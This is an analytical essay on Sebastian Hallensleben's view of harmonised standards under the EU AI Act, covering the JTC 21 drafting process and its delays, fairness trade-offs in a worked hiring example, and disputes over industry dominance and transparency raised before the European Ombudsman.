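# Sebastian Hallensleben on the role and legitimacy of standards in AI regulation

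## What harmonised standards do under the AI Act, and Hallensleben's part in writing them

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its heaviest obligations fall on providers of high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, or as safety components in regulated products. These providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Lawmakers left nearly all the detail of how to do this to harmonised standards, which private organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the part of the law the standard covers.

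Sebastian Hallensleben has chaired JTC 21, the committee that writes these standards. It is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standardisation organisations whose members are national standards bodies. According to his ETSI biography, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, he previously headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, and he co-chairs work on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. His slides for a talk in Nicosia on 27 January, *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (Hallensleben, 2026), still gave his title as chair of JTC 21.

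He also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief trust officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, and part of the Nicosia talk came from Resaro's slides. In them, the company called for AI quality standards that rest on automated technical tests "rather than reams of documentation". A testing company stands to gain if standards take that form, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, a short paper for a Cambridge University Press journal, Hallensleben (2025) disclosed the chairmanship and declared no competing interests. Resaro appears only in the author biography.

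Hallensleben chairs JTC 21, which has five working groups on strategy, operational matters, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. In late 2024 he counted more than 140 experts in the committee, more than 40 work items, and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 further experts in national committees that follow the work. He called it the biggest standardisation effort in Europe to date. By January 2026 he put the number of experts in the committee at about 200.

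### From legal requirement to cited standard

These experts work under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's system for product law since 2008. It grew out of a 1985 reform that limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left technical detail to standards.

Lawmakers first wrote the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of them in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission then issued a standardisation request, a formal order with a list of standards and a deadline. It sent the first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version fitted to the finished law. According to the Commission's public guidance, the list covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements).

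JTC 21 drafts the standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they write none of the text. There were seven of these observers when the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions and had opened an inquiry in September 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that existed at the time and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

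A finished draft goes out to public enquiry, where any interested party can comment through a national standards body. The committee works through the comments, and the members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote.

The standard has no legal force yet. The Commission must first assess it, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, the reviewers check whether the text is consistent with EU law, whether it is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people could reproduce its tests. For the AI standards, the Commission has decided to rely on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often uses. If the reviewers are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This step, called citation, triggers the presumption of conformity. An annex to the standard shows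 which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. As a fallback, it can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

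Public authorities control the beginning and end of the process, and private bodies control most of the middle. How closely the Commission should supervise the middle stage is disputed. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness at that stage.

### Are standards faster than laws?

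Hallensleben's 2025 paper gives two reasons for dividing the work between legislation and standards. Lawmakers lack specialist technical expertise, and complex legislation takes years to develop, propose and negotiate, so the law falls behind the technology. Standards bodies generally have the expertise, and Hallensleben adds that in many cases they can also work on "somewhat faster timescales than regulation". It therefore makes sense for legislation to set the objectives and for standards to supply a practical way of reaching them.

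The point about expertise is hard to dispute. Even the Commission, answering a complaint that industry dominates JTC 21, said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry knowledge.

The point about speed has not held up well. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared about three years later, in July 2024. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, so the committee started at about the same time as the legislators. Its first deadline was April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed that date and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation followed on 14 October, according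 to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. By then nearly three and a half years had passed since the original request, and the standard covers one of the ten areas.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, though Hallensleben's January slides already had a question mark after that date. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the start was delayed partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities that are meant to enforce the rules.

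Several points count in Hallensleben's favour. He hedged his claim, which concerned technical standardisation in global bodies such as ISO and IEC, where experts propose a project once enough organisations see value in it. In the same paper, he explains that harmonised standards work differently. The Commission sets a list and a delivery date, which "creates a certain tension" among people used to choosing their own topics and pace. The experts also spent their first year under the request working towards a law that was still changing. He adds that standardisation in a new field usually begins only when the technology has reached some stability, which is hard to expect of AI.

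This helps explain the delay, but it also narrows the claim about speed. If standards are quick mainly when industry picks the subject and the technology has settled, then speed is a poor reason to rely on them in the AI Act, where neither condition holds. The delays may not be limited to AI. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October that the Commission wants to make the whole European standardisation system faster. CEN and CENELEC have also taken steps to speed up the AI drafts, which somewhat weaken the way they reach consensus, as discussed later.

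As of late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only cited standard and the others were still in development. Most of the drafts were due to go through public enquiry between November 2025 and May 2026, so much of the writing should be done. They still need final votes and the Commission's assessment, and the first high-risk rules apply in about a year. The Commission hadn't requested any standards by October for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of these models can follow a code of practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

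### What a CV-screening firm gets out of it

Take a firm that sells software for sorting job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names exactly this kind of tool as high-risk. From 2 December 2027 the firm will have to meet the full set of requirements. (If it puts a version on the market before that date, the rules will generally reach that version only once the firm makes significant changes to its design.)

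Without a cited standard, the firm has to work out for itself what the law's general wording requires of a CV sorter. It must decide how to measure accuracy when employers disagree about who the best candidate was, how much of each decision the system should log, and which gaps in the training data matter. It records its choices in its technical documentation and hopes that the authorities agree. An authority in one country might accept an approach that another rejects.

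Now suppose that the Commission has cited a standard on data quality and the firm has followed it. The authorities must presume that the firm meets the Act's data requirements, as far as the standard covers them. In the Commission's words, this puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity". The firm can show that it followed the standard instead of having to defend its method from scratch.

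"Disprove" also means that the presumption can be rebutted. If an authority finds that the software unlawfully marks down older applicants, the firm can't settle the matter by producing its paperwork. Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and the other member states must also indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard are among the causes. The presumption therefore reduces legal uncertainty, probably by a lot, but Hallensleben puts it a little too strongly when he writes that it "removes legal uncertainties for organisations". Reducing uncertainty for organisations also doesn't necessarily protect the people whose CVs go through the system.

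Harmonised standards are voluntary. A firm can comply with the AI Act by another method, but it must then show that the method works. Hallensleben calls the standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance", which seems about right, though a small company without a legal department may be unable to afford any alternative.

In December 2026, the firm could build its internal procedures around EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how an organisation that provides AI systems sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system. This corresponds to Article 17 of the Act. Using the standard would help the firm show that it has an orderly way of developing and checking its product. It would give no presumption that the product is accurate or its training data adequate, because those requirements sit in other articles and the standards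 for them aren't ready. The firm could also buy the draft standard on logging, available for download from iTeh Standards (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026), and design its system accordingly. That might be sensible preparation, but a draft has no legal effect, and the final version may differ.

The legal wording is somewhat inconsistent even for Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out quality management. The Commission has nonetheless treated Article 17 as a provision for which a standard can give a presumption, and the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the wider group of obligations that includes Article 17. A firm that relies on EN 18286 is probably safe, but the wording leaves some room for a legal challenge.

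A provider of hiring software, such as the CV-screening firm, assesses its own conformity whether or not it follows a standard, so no independent body has to examine the product before it goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors, known in EU law as notified bodies.

Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system can choose to do its own assessment if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If it hasn't, or has no standards to apply, it must go to a notified body. Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards for the product. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications,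 covering all of the Act's requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity. Quality management isn't one of those requirements, so applying EN 18286 does not help a manufacturer qualify for that option.

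## Whether technical standards can settle questions of values and fundamental rights

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with safety, such as how well a product resists fire or which chemicals a toy may contain. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with these rights. For the CV-screening firm, this means a standard on data quality has to deal with bias, and people disagree about what bias is and how much is tolerable.

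Hallensleben bases his division of labour between law and standards on the idea that political choices belong to lawmakers. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025), he listed "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the risks facing JTC 21.

This is a democratic argument. A company that failed to get a requirement removed from the law shouldn't get a second chance in a working group that few people follow. Hallensleben pointed to two safeguards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the Act, takes an active part in JTC 21's discussions, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provides guidance papers on controversial topics.

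The argument works well where lawmakers have made a choice, but a committee can't settle the questions they left open just by respecting the law. For example, the Act requires providers of hiring software to examine their data for possible biases and to take appropriate measures against them, but doesn't specify how to measure bias. Hallensleben's case therefore also depends on the claim that people can turn abstract values into something concrete enough to check.

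### Taking justice through four levels

He was working on this problem before the Commission proposed the Act. In *Operationalising Trust*, Hallensleben (2023) wrote that he led the work on an April 2020 framework for AI ethics. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, set out this framework in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). By then, organisations had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, nearly all naming similar values, but it was unclear how a company should put those values into practice or how an oversight body could check whether it had.

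The framework breaks each value down into criteria, indicators and observables. Justice, for example, goes through the four levels like this:

- The value is the general ethical concern, in this case justice.
- A criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value. One criterion for justice is that someone has assessed the different sources of potential bias.
- An indicator is a question that helps to monitor the criterion, such as whether anyone has analysed the training data for potential biases.
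- Observables are graded answers to that question. They run from a plain "no" to the best answer, which is that the system ensures demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity.

Demographic parity means that the system selects the same share of people from each group. Equality of odds means that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of unqualified people. Equality of opportunity requires equal chances across groups only for qualified people.

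The group proposed combining the answers into a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a grade from A to G for each of six values. It recommended setting minimum requirements for each grade instead of averaging the answers, so that a good answer on one indicator couldn't make up for a bad answer on another. It also used a separate matrix to classify uses by how much harm the system could do and how dependent people were on its decisions. Regulators could then demand higher grades for riskier uses.

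The group wrote that a "normative load" runs through all four levels, and didn't claim that experts could derive the lower levels from the higher ones by logic. It gave the example of a lake. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, but a very low concentration is worse for the fish, so people who fish there may prefer more. Choosing phosphate as the indicator doesn't settle whose interest comes first.

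If choosing an indicator is as much a value judgement as choosing a value, then political objectives are hard to separate cleanly from technical means, and standards writers make value judgements even when they fully respect the law. The group's answer was to negotiate each level with the people involved, and to describe AI systems while leaving regulators and users to decide what was acceptable. A later specification that builds on the framework, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, likewise sets no minimum requirements, though companies and public bodies can add their own.

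A harmonised standard can't easily be purely descriptive. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the law, so the standard has to specify what is enough to comply.

### Choices that the Act leaves open

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale went through the Commission's original proposal article by article, looking for decisions that depend on values. The final Act differs in places, but most of his questions still apply. Under Article 9, on risk management, someone has to decide whether to count only harms such as losing a job or also harms such as stereotyping, and whether to look at individuals or groups. Under Article 10, on data, developers have to state their assumptions about what the data measure. Veale notes, for example, that grades are not the same as achievement and that crime records show only the crimes that someone observed.

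The articles on logging, human oversight and accuracy raise similar problems. To check whether a system threatens the right to good administration, a provider might have to log a lot of data about people. A standards writer could choose whether to require a warning to the user when a system is 80% confident in a result. An accuracy measure could penalise a system that works badly for a minority, or good results for everyone else could hide the problem.

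Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards should not settle questions of fundamental rights. Whether a system has violated someone's rights depends heavily on context, and they think a judge has to decide. A standard can define the available fairness measures and ensure that everyone calculates them the same way, but it should not specify which measure to use in a particular case, what threshold to meet or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Safety standards set thresholds, for fire resistance for example, but Gornet and Maxwell think that a threshold for unfairness would amount to an accepted level of discrimination, which the law doesn't allow.

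The legal point is strong, but a court usually rules after someone has complained, and by then a hiring tool may have sorted many thousands of CVs. Even if judges eventually decide the question, the provider must first choose some measure or launch the product without checking it.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, accept that lawmakers have good reasons to leave detail to standards bodies. They worry, however, that the committee could produce a standard too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive to suit the variety of AI systems and social values. They also see a problem of legitimacy, because standards bodies arguably lack the authority to answer the hard questions themselves. If the bodies instead wait for consensus among groups with conflicting interests, they may never get it.

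Some evidence suggests that vagueness is the more likely result. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and concluded that standards bodies were "playing it safe" with high-level texts that recycle the content of ethics charters. The thesis was last updated in March 2025, before most of the drafts went out to public enquiry, so the final standards may be more specific.

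### 200 job applicants

An invented example shows why it is so hard to be specific. The CV-screening firm's tool sorts 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified for the job. Suppose the tool identifies exactly who is qualified.

If it selects exactly the qualified people, it makes no mistakes, but it picks 60% of group A and only 30% of group B. The tool satisfies equality of odds and fails demographic parity. The firm can equalise the selection rates in several ways, and all of them have a cost:

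| People selected from A and B | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 (exactly the qualified) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 45 and 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 30 |

Equal selection rates lead to at least 30 mistakes. Say the firm selects *k* people from each group, with *k* between 30 and 60. It rejects 60 − *k* qualified people from group A and selects *k* − 30 unqualified people from group B, which adds up to 30 whatever *k* is. (Outside that range the total is higher.) A standard could instead allow a gap between the rates. A gap of 10 percentage points would lower the minimum to 20 mistakes. In this example, each extra point of tolerance avoids one mistake and leaves the selection rates one point further apart.

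A standard can't sensibly require both kinds of fairness here. Let *q* be the share of qualified people that the tool selects and *u* the share of unqualified people. Equality of odds requires *q* and *u* to be the same in both groups. The tool then selects 60*q* + 40*u* people from group A and 30*q* + 70*u* from group B, and these numbers are equal only if *q* = *u*. A qualified applicant would then have no better chance than an unqualified one, just as if the firm drew lots.

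Yet in the 2020 framework, the best answer to the question about training data requires both at once. Because the label works by minimum requirements, this one entry could keep every useful hiring tool from getting the top grade for justice. The entry shows how easily a reasonable-looking technical table can contain an impossible requirement, but it would be unfair to treat it as a refutation of the method, since the AI Ethics Impact Group called its examples work in progress.

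If the standard requires equal selection rates, the committee has decided that closing the gap is worth 30 mistakes, some of which may affect qualified people in group A. If it requires equality of odds, the committee has decided to accept a two-to-one gap as long as qualifications explain it. Both positions are defensible, and the committee can't choose between them on statistical grounds.

The right choice may also depend on where the gap came from. The firm might have learned who counts as qualified from past hiring decisions. If employers used to overlook good candidates from group B, the true number of qualified people in that group could also be 60. Selecting 60 from each group would then be right, and the tool that looked perfect would be turning away 30 qualified people. The firm couldn't tell this from the hiring records alone.

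Alternatively, the standard could require only that the provider choose a measure and document its reasons. One vendor could then sell a tool that selects 60 and 30 people, and another a tool that selects 45 and 45. Both would have followed the standard, so the authorities would have to presume that both met the requirement. Veale therefore regards leaving the decision to providers as a value choice too.

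Documentation still gives an authority or a court a record to examine. A rejected applicant can also rely on discrimination law, which the presumption doesn't cover. The standard could also require providers to report their results on several measures. That would fit the limits Gornet and Maxwell propose and make it harder for a firm to publish only the most flattering number.

### Process, outcomes and quality levels

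A standard that requires a provider to document a choice regulates the provider's process, while one that limits the gap between groups regulates an outcome. Standards bodies tend to favour regulating process. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Hallensleben as saying that this can be unsatisfactory because it "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

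The campaign group then warns in its report that a system with a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product complies with EU law, could still be biased. This warning is not part of Hallensleben's quote, but it follows fairly directly from what he said. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, made the same point to the group. He said a company can carry out every required step for finding and addressing bias, "and then the harm may still be there". Gornet and Maxwell mention precedents from product safety, in which breast implants and glucose monitors carried the CE mark but were seriously defective.

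Hallensleben's concession was consistent with his earlier work. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group warned that a pure process approach may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group wanted to combine requirements on process with requirements on the system itself.

His current remedy places more emphasis on testing the system. Resaro and others have started the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), a project meant as a first step towards standards. In *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, Hallensleben (2025) compares today's AI buyer to someone who asks a car dealer how fast a car is and hears only that it is probably the fastest. In his Nicosia slides, he proposed describing quality separately for each cluster of similar uses, with about two dozen indicators and a handful of quality levels, measured largely by automated tests.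 The slides also covered the AI Trust Alliance, a group still in discussion at the time, under the heading "widening the scope from trustworthiness to quality".

Gornet, one of the critics, also recommends standards for specific uses, because rules that cover every kind of AI can't be precise. A standard written only for hiring tools could avoid the vagueness that Davis and Schmidt fear. But Veale's warning still applies, since a more specific standard contains more value choices. A narrower focus makes a standard more useful, but it gives the standard's writers no more authority to choose between the 60-and-30 tool and the 45-and-45 tool.

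ASQI could make such differences visible. An index for hiring software might include the gap in selection rates as one indicator and the share of qualified people rejected as another. Both are easy to calculate once someone has decided who is qualified, but someone would still have to decide which result earns the top level. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes principles such as fairness as "largely unverifiable in any given deployment" and offers ASQI as the answer, but it also lists deciding what is "good enough" among the difficulties.

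The comparison with buying a car also has a weakness, because a car buyer usually drives the car, while an employer buys a hiring tool whose results affect the applicants. The employer may care more about speed and cost than about qualified people it never meets. According to *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index Engineer (ASQI Engineer)*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, organisations can run indexes they have written themselves. This is convenient for buyers, but it gives applicants no say over what the index measures.

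Several of the 2020 indicators for justice would be hard to turn into automated tests, including whether affected groups can take part in decisions about the system, whether anyone can start a complaint about bias, and what working conditions are like for the people who label the data. Hallensleben's phrase "to a large extent" allows for other kinds of evidence, and Resaro's *New whitepaper released* notes that many quality indicators will help with compliance under laws such as the AI Act. But in 2025 he described ASQI's metrics as "performance-focused", which seems accurate. ASQI can measure the parts of a right that someone has already turned into a number, but it doesn't settle which number to use.

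### Who answers for the choice

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make it hard to treat these decisions as private technical advice. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Gornet and Maxwell explain that the judges also gave weight to the Commission's control over the procedure.

In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them access to four harmonised standards that were available only for a fee. A lower court sided with the Commission, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. According to Gornet and Maxwell,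 the Court doesn't seem to have questioned the copyright in standards, and it is unclear whether the EU must now publish all of them or only disclose them on request.

Neither judgment decided whether a standard may settle a question of fundamental rights, but together they make the question more important. If JTC 21 writes a fairness measure into a standard and the Commission cites that standard, the measure becomes part of EU law, and a rejected applicant has a strong claim to read it. The rulings also partly support Hallensleben, because they tie the standard to a public institution that can be held accountable for it.

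The Commission appears to have accepted some of that responsibility. In *European standardization in flux* (June 2026), Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission has involved itself in AI standards in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights. Its officials formally have no say over the text, but two JTC 21 experts indicated that officials had weighed in when working group drafts didn't match the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this finding with caution. They conducted ten interviews, all off the record, and couldn't verify what happens in confidential meetings.

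This makes Hallensleben's division of labour look less clear in practice. Officials help settle value questions during drafting, after lawmakers have finished and before any judge is involved. That is probably better than leaving the experts to guess. But the Commission isn't the legislature, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that overt interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

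The standards bodies have also sought outside help. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) announced in January that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would advise on AI standards. The agency can join discussions and submit contributions, but it became involved rather late, since the first drafts were already due for public enquiry by then. Its advice also can't turn a contested choice between fairness measures into a technical one.

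The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications if harmonised standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has recommended using that power. The Commission could then choose the fairness measure for hiring tools itself and defend the decision in public. As long as it has no plans to do so, the choice stays with the members of JTC 21 or, if they leave it open, with the firms that sell the tools.

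## Whether consensus among stakeholders makes the standards legitimate

A standards committee needs some authority to decide how to measure bias in a hiring tool. In his 2025 paper, Hallensleben argued that standardisation gets its legitimacy from consensus and inclusion. He wrote that it "is not democratic, even though voting does play a role in its processes", whereas EU legislation gets its legitimacy from the democratic institutions that draft and adopt it.

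Hallensleben uses "consensus" to mean that experts keep working on a draft until most stakeholders can agree on it. "Most" has no exact threshold, but people in the field generally take it to mean close to unanimity. Inclusion means that a committee has to represent the full range of groups that a standard affects. If a group is missing, the committee's officers have a duty to contact it and "try to pull them into the work". As chair of JTC 21, Hallensleben shares this duty.

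In his Nicosia slides, Hallensleben described standardisation as having two deliverables, a visible set of consistent technical documents and an invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders". He marked the consensus as the source of legitimacy. It has to bridge divisions between large and small companies, EU and non-EU companies, firms that provide AI and firms that deploy it, the safety and security communities, and industry and civil society. Job applicants and other people subject to AI decisions are not listed separately, so they depend on civil society to represent them.

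The advantage of requiring near-unanimity instead of a majority vote is that a small group can't simply be outvoted. A trade union expert who objects to a weak clause on bias can hold up the draft until the others respond, so the number of seats on each side matters less. But the objector has to be in the meeting, know the procedure and be able to keep objecting for months. The same rule also lets a company that wants a vague standard block the draft. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to "enforceable requirements".

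He also accepts that practice falls short of the theory. Some experts work full time on standards for large companies, while those from academia and civil society often fit the work around other jobs and struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts also know the procedures better and "find it easier to advance the agenda of their employer". For a fuller account of how standards bodies work, Hallensleben points to a 2023 report by the legal scholar Hans-W. Micklitz, available from the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC. He writes that it mirrors his own experience as chair, which endorses Micklitz's description of the system but not necessarily his conclusions.

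In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) raised the more basic objection that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Paying for more civil society experts to attend would help with expertise but would do less for legitimacy, unless one accepts Hallensleben's view that agreement among affected groups can substitute for a democratic mandate.

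### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders can't easily check whether JTC 21 includes everyone affected. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal without consent who else was there. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added some names from other people's posts and from speaker profiles, and found 143 people.

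The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cited a different source, a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform. The table shows how the people in the LinkedIn count might fit the questionnaire's categories.

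| Group in the LinkedIn count | People | Share | Part of the questionnaire's "more than half"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% | No |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% | Possibly, as independents |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% | Yes |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% | Yes |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% | Public authorities and independents, yes |

Which side has the majority could depend on the consultants. If everyone in the last row works for a public authority or is independent, the non-industry side has 65 people, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants also describe themselves as independent, it has 72, a narrow majority.

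Different response rates could produce a similar gap. In a hypothetical committee of 200, 110 people work for companies and consultancies. If 44 of them and 54 of the other 90 answer a questionnaire about diversity, industry makes up 55% of the committee but 45% of the respondents.

The LinkedIn count has weaknesses too. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the count was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's role, but saw no reason to expect bias in who lists the work online. There may be some bias, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and civil servants usually don't.

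However, the Commission told the campaign group in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety laws. Industry, including consultancies, therefore probably had a majority in early 2025, or close to one. A published list of affiliations would show whether it did.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US firms, which is about 13 of the 143 people, or 9%. Euronews (2025) instead applied the percentage to companies and consultancies together, which would make it about 19 people. More than half of the corporate representatives were European.

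### Votes, money and procedure

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Experts draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts after the members of each national body agree on a position.

A few national standards bodies publish their membership lists, which are firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French body, and civil society 4%. At BSI, the British body, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

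A US company with offices in several European countries can pay to join the national body in each. Where it has no office, it can hire a consultant, according to the campaign group's sources. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024. Heading these delegations gives Microsoft a good opportunity to shape their positions, but it doesn't give the company three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national body agreed on.

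This can distort consensus as well as voting. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, who turned out to "have the same line manager". That is one person's recollection, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, had also seen experts from the same company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. If a chair judges consensus by how widely people in the room agree, a company can make its own interest look like several independent ones.

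Small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers have a different route. Annex III of the EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, provides for an EU-funded organisation to represent each of them. (This is not the AI Act's Annex III.) The funding figures below are yearly averages for all their standardisation work, not just AI:

| Annex III organisation | Represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
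|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

None of the four has a vote. According to the Commission's evaluation of the system, EU funding covers most of their costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said it was often not enough. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said gathering feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

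They do have some influence, though. SBS convenes Working Group 2 and runs its discussions, and the group is responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 14 October 2025 the group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft. This draft became EN 18286. The agreement is good evidence that the kind of consensus Hallensleben describes is possible, although quality management is probably less contentious than bias.

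The trade unions' task group, which began in January 2023 as a joint initiative with SBS, publishes the newsletter and has proposed measures to improve participation. Other groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, also participate actively.

The complaint that Big Tech dominates seems at odds with another of Hallensleben's observations, that the experts needed for generative AI standards mostly work for companies such as OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Meta, which are busy competing and don't prioritise sending their engineers. Both can be true. Microsoft and IBM had the most US representatives in the LinkedIn count, but a company can send standards specialists without sending its model developers. Hallensleben was also explaining why work on generative AI had barely started, not describing attendance in JTC 21 as a whole. But if he is right, the committee may have a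 large corporate presence without some of the expertise that is supposed to justify it.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

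In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards, or for how the standards bodies produce them. In its reply to the Ombudsman on 12 February 2026, it accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content was up to CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission resisted the demands for disclosure. It said it had no record of the experts' affiliations, apart from which national body had appointed them. It argued that the Court of Justice's ruling on access to standards didn't extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only after citation. Releasing these documents, it said, would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that applying the rules on expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems,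 because those rules ban conflicts of interest.

The point about conflicts of interest is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. An expert from Microsoft could keep the seat and be publicly listed with that affiliation. The Commission's only response to this part of the complaint was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied either. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest in disclosure covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on how the Commission could legally require more openness.

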